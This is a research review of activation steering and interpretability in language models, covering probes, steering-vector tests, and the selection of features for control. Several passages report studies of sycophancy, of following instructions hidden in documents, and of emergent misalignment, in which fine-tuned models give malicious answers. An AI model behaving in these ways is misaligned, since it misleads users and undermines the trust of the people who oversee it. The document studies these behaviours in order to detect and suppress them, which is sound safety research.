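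The edits did affect the output. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, shifting them towards one of the option letters. The same code also had a modest effect on refusal, with the best setting raising refusals from four to nine on 50 borderline requests.

Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating random directions on a smaller set of questions made almost no difference on average. The direction therefore affects the model's output, unlike the bystander b, which could be edited without any effect. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, or is part of it. In either case, steering every answer along the direction would make some answers worse while improving others.

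Liu measures the overlap by computing how much of a direction's squared length lies outside the average direction of the three kinds of error in the study. This share is 12% for overthinking and 99.9% for refusal, and Liu proposes it as a possible sign of steerability. But nearly any direction unrelated to medical errors would score close to 100%, including a random one that steers nothing, so a high score is little evidence that a direction will work. A low score might still indicate a risk of side effects.

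Liu also reports that the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering on individual questions (r = −0.002). The paper doesn't explain how Liu calculated this figure or which probe and steering setting it applies to, so the accuracy results are much stronger evidence.

An edit that depends on the activation may do better than a fixed one. Liu trained a small network to move the activations of overthinking errors towards those of correct answers. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, as 140 wrong answers became correct and 104 correct answers became wrong. That gain is small, given that accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but used ten times as much compute.

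The detector was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, higher than measures based on the model's output probabilities. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be right raised accuracy by 5.5 points. As with the number puzzle that Nwadike and colleagues studied, the probe can help identify wrong answers, but it doesn't provide the right ones.

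### Detecting a behaviour before it happens

Liu's probe reads a finished answer, by which time it is too late to change the reasoning behind it. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, argue that steering vectors often have the same problem. Researchers usually compute these vectors from text that already shows the behaviour, but steering has to influence a decision the model hasn't made yet.

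They studied four reasoning models (8 to 32 billion parameters), which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The six behaviours included refusal, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document. To find out when a model's behaviour is settled, they truncated each response after each sentence in turn and had the model complete it ten times. If seven of the ten completions comply with a request, the estimated probability of complying at that point is 70%.

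They then trained linear probes to predict this probability from the activation at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. These accuracies are hard to compare because some behaviours are rare. One model chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its unsteered answers, so always predicting "no" would probably do well there. But in every setting, the probes' estimates were closer to the actual probability than the dataset's average was, so the probes picked up information about individual responses.

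For comparison, Kortukov and colleagues trained the same kind of probe only on the final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. Its predictions during the reasoning were worse for every behaviour. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer.

They conclude that models have different representations for a behaviour they have already shown and one they are likely to show. The comparison supports this, but the second probe was also tested on a kind of text it had never seen in training, so part of its disadvantage may come from general differences between reasoning and final answers, such as style and length.

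The better predictors did help to control the models, though by selecting text rather than editing activations. Before each new sentence, the model writes several candidates, and the method keeps the one that a small nonlinear probe scores as most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. In a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, selecting against sycophancy lowered the rate of sycophantic verdicts from 69.7% to 13.8%, and selecting for it raised the rate to 93.9%. The probe only has to rank sentences that the model might have written anyway, so the method does not assume that editing activations to change the probe's output would also change the behaviour.

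The experiments therefore don't show whether adding the direction of a future-predicting probe would steer well. The usual difference in means, computed from final answers, was often effective too, and it steered the 32-billion-parameter model more strongly than sentence selection on most behaviours. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it was stronger on three behaviours but ruined nearly all the replies on the other three. Sentence selection usually kept replies readable, although 18% of gpt-oss-20b's replies broke the required format when the model was steered towards more wealth-seeking. So a direction computed from text written after a decision has been made can still change later decisions.

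### Can success be predicted before steering?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test called linear accessibility. It applies the logit lens to the activations at one layer and counts how often the highest-scoring token is the correct next token:

A(ℓ) = (prompts where the logit lens at layer ℓ ranks the right token first) / (all prompts)

If the right token comes first for 14 of 20 prompts, A is 0.7. Unlike a trained probe, A only counts information that already lies along the model's output directions, which should make it more relevant to steering. For example, if the difference in means for "Europe" points towards the output row for "Europe", adding that difference to a late layer should raise the token's logit.

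Billa tested the measure on families of prompts with two possible answers, such as continents, using about 22 prompts per answer and a consistent template. For each family, Billa added the difference in means between the two answers to prompts with the non-target answer and recorded how much the target answer's probability rose.

In each of five models, a family's highest accessibility at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continent family had an accessibility of 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. Accessibility in one model also correlated with steering effects in others. For example, the correlation between accessibility in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.85.

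A trained probe was much less useful for choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Accessibility was zero in those layers and rose only in the last third of the model. In one example, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 13 changed nothing, but with steering at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

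Accessibility and steering effects both tend to increase with depth, which explains some of their correlation across layers. With depth held constant, the correlation was still 0.51. For four of five broader sets of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For the fifth, geography, accessibility was highest at layer 25 but steering worked best at layer 22, and steering at layer 25 gave only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

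Part of the correlation across families also comes from those where accessibility and the steering effect are both near zero. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

Steering had almost no effect on some families with reasonable accessibility. For odd and even numbers, accessibility was 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The word "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens the steering direction promoted. So the right answer can be at the top of the logit lens even when the direction computed from the difference between two groups of prompts doesn't favour it.

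For gender, accessibility was 0.50 but the gain was only 0.012, even though the direction favoured "she". Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But at 0.4 a probability is close to its most responsive to changes in the logit, so a small rise in the logit should have had a visible effect, and something else probably limited the gain.

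Across the broader sets of prompts, the correlation between accessibility and steering was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. These sets included arithmetic, geography and analogies, and differed in format and in the number of possible answers. This is the most important failure for comparing behaviours, because accessibility can rank similar tasks with one-word answers but hasn't been shown to rank behaviours as different as refusal and medical reasoning.

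Liu tried to extend Billa's accessibility measure to overthinking and found an accessibility of 58.6%, compared with 81.5% for a probe. The gap doesn't test Billa's method, because Liu sets a threshold on readings along the overthinking direction instead of using the logit lens. The two percentages also come from different comparisons, since the 58.6% is for separating overthinking from other errors and the 81.5% is for separating it from correct answers.

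Nadaf's function vectors often worked at early layers where the logit lens found nothing, but this needn't contradict Billa's results. Billa's vectors promote one particular answer, which works best close to the output, whereas Nadaf's probably set which task the model performs. Low accessibility at an early layer is therefore a reason not to steer toward a specific word there, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of steering.

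## If steering works, does the model use the feature?

Galeone and colleagues found that a direction can detect invented entities almost perfectly and still steer badly. It is also risky to infer from successful steering that the model normally uses the feature. If raising a feature makes a model decline to answer, the model may ordinarily rely on that feature when it declines. But the edit may instead have produced the same replies through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

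Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B for ones that separate the films, cities, songs and basketball players the model knows about from those it doesn't. One of these features is more active on unknown entities, and steering with it made the instruction-tuned model decline nearly every question about them. This suggests that the model uses the feature to recognise what it doesn't know, a conclusion that Che and Li (2026) tested in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*

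### Sufficiency and use

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature. Association means that the feature's value differs between inputs with and without the behaviour. Control means that some edit to the feature, however large, changes the behaviour. Sufficiency means that setting the feature to the value it naturally has when the behaviour occurs is enough to produce the behaviour. Use means that the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature. Detection scores are evidence of association, and ordinary steering is evidence of control. To test sufficiency and use, Che and Li set the feature only to values it has on real inputs.

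Each question about an unknown entity is matched with a question of the same type about a known one. The natural contrast is B₁ − B₀, where B₁ is the share of unknown-entity questions that the model declines and B₀ is the share of known-entity questions that it declines. If the model declines 80% of unknown-entity questions and 20% of known-entity questions, the natural contrast is 60 percentage points.

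Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question, and measures sufficiency:

installation = (B₀ after copying − B₀) / (B₁ − B₀)

If the model now declines 50% of the known-entity questions instead of 20%, installation is 30/60 = 0.5.

Removal copies the value the other way, from the known-entity question into the unknown-entity one:

removal = (B₁ − B₁ after copying) / (B₁ − B₀)

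If the share declined falls from 80% to 65%, removal is 15/60 = 0.25.

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. With that edit still in place, the researchers set the feature back to its original value at its own, later layer:

rescue = (share after restoring − share with the earlier edit alone) / (B₁ − share with the earlier edit alone)

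If the earlier edit lowers the share from 80% to 40% and restoring the feature raises it to 60%, the feature recovers 20 of the 40 points lost. Rescue is then 0.5, so half of the edit's effect seems to pass through the feature. Removal and rescue both measure use, and Che and Li take the larger of the two as the strength of that use.

### The unknown-entity feature

The feature passed the usual tests. It separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.745. The published steering method adds the feature's decoder direction, scaled to about twice the length of the activation, from the last token of the entity's name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown entities, this raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

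Che and Li then set the feature to fixed values at the last token of the name only, on 400 new questions.

| Value of the feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| No edit (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value raised the share by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while the extreme value raised it by 12. The published steering had an effect of 46 points, but it also edits the tokens after the name, so the fair comparison is between the 1.5 points and the 12.

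Copying values between 148 matched pairs of questions gave a similar result. Installation carried 0.12 of the natural contrast (a net gain of five declined questions), and removal eliminated 0.07. The 95% interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature probably doesn't carry most of the contrast, but it could carry a third. Che and Li didn't run the rescue test on this feature, so 0.07 is a minimum for its use strength.

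They also tested a companion feature that is more active on known entities. Gemma answers more accurately when a question calls a video game *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it uses the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs of names, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name's last token into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The feature therefore accounts for almost none of the advantage that the activation carries.

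Setting a direction to a value it naturally takes can be enough to change behaviour. Che and Li set a refusal direction, at one layer and one token, to its average value on prompts that tell the model to refuse, and refusals rose by 29 points.

### Directions that pass one test and fail another

The results might be weak because of how the SAE divides up the activation, and the information about familiarity might lie elsewhere in it. Che and Li therefore ran the tests on the difference in mean activation between unknown and known entities, in Gemma 2 2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they included a set of features for a simple grammatical task.

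| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Difference in means, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 verb-agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Adding the Llama direction is nearly sufficient to make the model decline, but removing it has little effect. The Gemma direction shows the opposite pattern. One possible explanation is that Llama declines when any one of several signals is present, while Gemma needs several at once. Adding one signal would then make Llama decline but have little effect on Gemma, and removing one would stop Gemma from declining but have little effect on Llama.

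A direction that is sufficient on known entities should also restore the behaviour after an earlier edit. Llama's rescue score was low, but the earlier edit had left little to rescue, since it only lowered the share of declined questions from 75% to 62%. Restoring the direction brought the share to 66%, not far below the 70% that installing it produced on known entities.

The grammatical features are the clearest positive case. A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The nurse", and the reverse after "The nurses". Marks, Rager and colleagues had identified SAE features that carry this distinction in Pythia-70M, and Che and Li tested 147 of them together on nouns that were not used to select them. In a related test, random sets of features with the same size and frequency of activation had very little effect. The comparison with the entity features is uneven because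 this set covers six layers of a tiny model on a very simple task. The result shows that SAE features can pass all three tests, but it would be harder for one feature at one layer to pass them.

Even for this set, the scores depend on how the researcher writes the values into the model. The figures in the table come from adding the features' decoder directions. Another method searches for an edit that makes the SAE's encoder return the requested values almost exactly, but it lowered installation to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the activation itself as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit that brings the encoder closer to the requested values can have less of the intended effect on the model.

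### Routes that only an edit opens

The simplest way steering can work through a feature the model doesn't normally use is by pushing that feature beyond its natural range. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the feature exceeds 50. No natural value of the unknown-entity feature in Che and Li's test would activate that neuron, but a value of 118 would, and the neuron might then make the model decline.

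Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that even copying a natural reading can open such a route. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network passes x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is 0 for every input. Copying the reading along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network normally gives this output for input 5, but h₃, the unit it normally uses, still holds 1. Steering works here because the reading along the direction tracks the input through h₁, and copying that reading also changes h₂, which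 affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The task was to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the effect of copying the activation along it from one prompt to another. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that copying between prompts with the names in a different order would favour the wrong name. This removed 46.7% of the right name's lead in logits, whereas copying the entire layer's activations slightly increased the lead. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect through the layer's output weights, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the corresponding test. They think directions like the one in the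 MLP layer may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test, which removes the part of a direction that the output ignores, can also reject a genuine mechanism. They calculate that the direction for h₃ in the three-unit network keeps only 20% of its effect, but this figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the h₃ direction keeps its whole effect, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because a single output leaves only one direction after everything it ignores is removed. Either way, the test doesn't identify the real route in this network.

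They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying the reading changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, since several components share the task and one of them may shift the logits substantially without changing the prediction. Neither objection explains why one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it.

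Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general explanation of how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the first-order effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole. So if the whole has an effect of 1, a part can have an effect of 3 only if the rest has an effect of −2. A training objective that rewards larger effects favours such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with DAS on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the model's entire final state. Changing only the training objective, so that DAS matched the effect of the whole state, removed most of the excess.

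The same bias could affect causal selection. Picking the candidate with the largest effect may favour one whose effect is normally cancelled by the rest of the activation. Such a candidate may be a good choice for steering, but its effect is poor evidence of what the model does on its own.

It is less clear how often steering relies on hidden routes in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial routes to four models. These routes were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could disable them to see which interventions depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", DAS relied mainly on the artificial routes in 81% to 100% of its successes for three of the four kinds of route. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of route.

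But in the models without planted routes, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The standard interventions included adding up to five times the difference in means. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement showed signs of a hidden route.

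The 0.8% figure doesn't rule out hidden routes in which each neuron stays within its range but the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen's test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted routes of that kind. The tasks also involved a choice between two words, so the figure may not apply to long replies under the very strong steering that Ferrando and colleagues used.

### Many vectors can have the same effect

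Even when steering works through the model's normal computation, its success doesn't show which parts of the vector caused the effect. In the earlier example with a cause c and a bystander b, the output was 3c. Adding (2, 0), (2, 2) or (2, −10) to the activation raises the output by 6 in each case, although only (2, 0) points along the cause.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this for language models in terms of the Jacobian J, which gives the first-order effect of an edit on the logits. If v₀ is a vector that the output ignores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

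J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v and v + v₀ steer identically to first order. An exact v₀ may not exist, since a model has far more output tokens than activation dimensions. But Shafran and Geva counted few sensitive directions, which suggests that many vectors barely affect the output. The sensitive directions differ between contexts, so a vector that has little effect on one prompt may still matter on another.

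Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared the difference in means with a direction from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.54, yet steering with them gave scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the algebra, because two vectors that point in partly opposite directions would also give similar scores if neither had much effect.

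### Control for the engineer, use for the scientist

An engineer who wants a model to decline more questions about unknown entities only needs steering to do this without damaging other replies. It doesn't matter whether the edit works through the model's usual mechanism or a different one, nor does it matter that many other vectors would have worked equally well. The range of steering values still matters indirectly, because extreme values are more likely to have side effects.

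Successful steering does not support claims that depend on the model using the feature. A scientist makes such a claim by saying that the model declines to answer because the feature signals an unknown entity. A developer might also rely on one when ablating a feature to remove an ability, or when predicting from a feature's low value that the model will make up an answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that common interventions, including mean-difference edits and distributed alignment search (DAS), often move activations away from those that ordinary inputs produce. This is harmless to a claim about behaviour if the later layers ignore the change, but it can undermine a claim about mechanism if the change activates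 a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

Their work also shows a limit of Che and Li's tests. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each entry is natural. Installing a natural value can therefore create an unnatural activation. The tests avoid extreme values of the feature, but a high score does not prove that the model ordinarily works this way.

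### Why a failed ablation doesn't show that a feature is unused

Steering can't prove that the model uses a feature, so another test is to ablate the feature and measure how the behaviour changes. A large effect is evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature, at least when the replacement value is natural. A small effect is much harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss.

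McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads:

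self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measuring the head by ablation alone would understate its direct effect by more than half.

They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after an ablation. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the model's final normalisation, which divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of everything that remains.

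Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does. They say that compensating components were already counteracting the removed component before the ablation, and don't switch on in response to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 in response. Removing the first neuron also removes the 0.4 subtraction, so the lead falls by only 0.6, even though the first neuron directly contributes 1.

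Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in one or two important neurons while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these fractions may not hold for other components or other tasks.

Backups and opposition could both hide a feature's use from the removal test, but rescue can sometimes reveal it. When either of two components is enough for a behaviour, restoring one after an edit has disabled both brings the behaviour back. Rescue fails when the model needs both components and the researcher restores only one. Che and Li therefore treat a high score on either test as evidence of use, but don't treat low scores on both as proof that the model ignores the feature. They suggest that compensation may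 have lowered the removal score of the Llama direction and the rescue scores of both directions.

An ablation can also be too narrow. In Che and Li's refusal experiment, setting the direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Someone who tried only the narrow edit might conclude that refusal hardly depends on the direction.

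## How can a steering target be chosen and checked in practice?

Detection can cover every candidate with little compute, but steering gives more direct evidence that a feature changes the behaviour, so it is practical to use both. A researcher can find candidates by detection, rank them with gradients, steer with the top-ranked ones, and then confirm the best one on prompts that weren't used to choose it. A claim that the model itself relies on the target also requires the tests of use.

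### What each stage costs

Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 16,384 features, 50 prompts, and five steering strengths to try.

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Steer with every feature | 16,384 × 50 × 5 = 4,096,000 replies |
| Estimate every feature's effect from gradients | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Steer with the best 100 features | 100 × 50 × 5 = 25,000 replies |

At ten replies a second, generating the replies for the first row takes nearly five days, and for the last row about 42 minutes. A judge model then has to score them all.

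The gradient stage takes little compute because a single matrix multiplication covers all the features. Multiplying a prompt's gradient, g, by the decoder matrix gives g·d for each feature, which estimates the effect of adding one unit of that feature's decoder direction, d.

This requires an outcome that changes smoothly with the activation, which a judge's marks don't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the log-probability of a whole reply. From one prompt, they sample a reply with the unwanted behaviour and another without it. For each reply, they estimate how much its log-probability would fall if the reading along a feature's direction went back to its average value:

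score = (g·d)((h − h̄)·d)

Here h is the activation at one token of the prompt, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The score is averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the good reply's score is subtracted from the bad reply's. Using two replies per prompt doubles the number of passes, but this is still far fewer than steering needs.

This score is better for choosing a feature to remove than one to add. Suppose raising feature A by 1 adds 0.5 to the log-probability of a reply, and A is 3 above its average. Raising feature B by 1 adds 2, but B is at its average. A scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and B scores 2 × 0 = 0, although adding B's direction would have four times the effect of adding the same amount of A's. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone is the better guide to which features could steer the model towards a reply.

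A sensible shortlist includes the top features from both the detection and gradient rankings. Gradients can rank every feature quickly, but a gradient can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if a large edit would have a big effect. Detection also chose more influential sets of features than attribution on one of the four models that Guo and colleagues tested.

Directions learned from labels may be few enough to test by steering without a shortlist. In a 26-layer model, a probe, a causal probe and a difference in means at each layer make 78 candidates. Testing all of them at 250 replies each takes only 19,500 replies.

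### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of this procedure without the gradient stage. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on several sets of bad advice and looked for SAE features that controlled the change.

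Their SAE had 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a single strength. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that kept incoherent replies to 10% or less. At one reply per question, the two rounds of steering take about 70,000 replies. Trying every feature at all 15 strengths would take about 1.4 billion.

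The table lists the ten features that steered best, apparently in order of strength. The last column comes from a separate ranking based on activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions.

| Feature | Rank by activation change, test questions | Rank, fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
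| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fan fiction about conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The two criteria partly agree. The four best steering features are all in the top 100 by activation change. If activation change were unrelated to steering within the top 1,000, we'd expect only about one of the ten best to be there. But steering with only the top 100 would have missed the other six of the ten best, and steering with only the top ten would have found just one.

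Even a cut at 1,000 can be too strict. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. Of the ten features best at making misaligned models behave well again, the top one also had the largest fall in activation, but two others ranked only 860th and 950th by that measure, so features just beyond the cut may well have worked too.

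Dupre la Tour and Mossing later replaced the activation ranking with the gradient score, using 35 pairs of replies from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health advice. Compared with the top 100 features by activation change, the top 100 by gradient score included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The results were similar for a second behaviour, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the feature with the highest gradient score also steered the model most strongly towards the behaviour.

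In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between a feature's activation change and its steering effect in four open models. They considered only the top 200 features for each kind of bad advice, and steered with 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because a ranking that separates 1,000 features from 2.1 million may be uninformative among those near the top.

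The descriptions, which are also based on detection, were more useful. About 20% of the selected features produced misalignment. In three models, Vetter and colleagues compared the selected features with random features from the same top 200. The best coherent misalignment rates averaged 2% to 5% for the selected features and 0.2% or less for the random ones.

### Controls for the steering test

Any large enough edit can change what a model writes, so the first control is to add random directions of the same length as the steering direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this control and two stricter ones to test difference-in-means directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One stricter control recomputes the direction after randomly swapping the two labels within pairs of examples. The other scales random directions until they disturb the output on unrelated prompts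 as much as the real direction does. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls had effects close to zero.

Comparing a candidate with 20 random directions is only a rough test. A useless direction has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20, so about five of every 100 useless candidates would pass. When the candidates come from a shortlist, random features from the same pool are a better comparison if the researcher also tunes their strength, as Vetter and colleagues did.

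In their first round, Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 features at the same strength, so they may have rejected some that would have worked at a different strength. If each feature is steered at its own strength, the same limit on incoherent text must apply to all of them. Otherwise, the strongest edit may score highest by producing nonsense that a judge mistakes for the behaviour.

Subtracting the direction is another useful check. If adding and subtracting it affect the behaviour in the same way, the edit may simply be damaging the model. Raj steered towards and away from three behaviours on open-ended questions and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 4.

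| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered.

A feature that works in only one direction may still be useful. Many of the helpful-assistant features that OpenAI found could correct a misaligned model, but subtracting them from a normal model did little to make it misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that how strongly a feature induced misalignment didn't predict how well subtracting it removed misalignment. Researchers should therefore choose a target by testing candidates with the kind of edit they plan to make.

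The hallucination result also shows why the final test needs a different outcome measure from the one used for selection. Raj chose the layers and strengths on two-choice questions, where steering worked, but the problem appeared only in free text. Likewise, if a feature was chosen because it promotes certain tokens, the final test should measure something other than how often those tokens appear.

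### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Suppose none of 100 features has any effect, and 10% of unsteered replies show the behaviour. With 50 replies per feature, the measured rates will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 22% on average. A researcher who reported only the feature with the highest rate would wrongly claim that steering it had doubled the rate of the behaviour.

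The problem remains when some features do work. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across features, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4, which is about right for 50 replies. If both are roughly bell-shaped, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it appears to be 12.5 points above average. Its expected true lead is

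12.5 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 4.5 points

The winner is still the best choice on this evidence, but nearly two thirds of its apparent lead is luck. With 200 replies per feature, the noise falls to 2 points, and the winner appears to lead by about 9 points, with an expected true lead of 6.3. More replies therefore improve both the choice and the estimate.

To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher fixes the target, layer and strength, then measures the effect once on new prompts. If the result is disappointing and they choose again, they need another set of new prompts. Wang and colleagues ranked the features, tuned the strengths and measured the main steering effects on the same 44 questions, so the reported effects may be somewhat too high. They also steered on a broader set of prompts, where the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the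 feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

Raj fixed every setting before the final test. Across 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data, so selection barely inflated the result. But Raj made each choice from a few dozen layers and eight strengths, with one direction per layer, and the effects were large. A search through thousands of features with weak effects would probably overstate the best feature's effect by much more.

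### Side effects on other behaviours

A target with a large effect on the intended behaviour may also change many other behaviours. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that features chosen by gradient attribution to a probe's output had much larger effects on that output than features chosen by correlation, but were slightly less selective.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such changes for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered with difference-in-means directions at five strengths, within a range that kept the text coherent. They used a language model to score every reply on all 67 behaviours, then fitted a line relating each behaviour's score to steering strength.

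Steering one behaviour had significant side effects on 22 to 33 others, or between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering often made replies either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. A second judge model largely agreed with the scores, but blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

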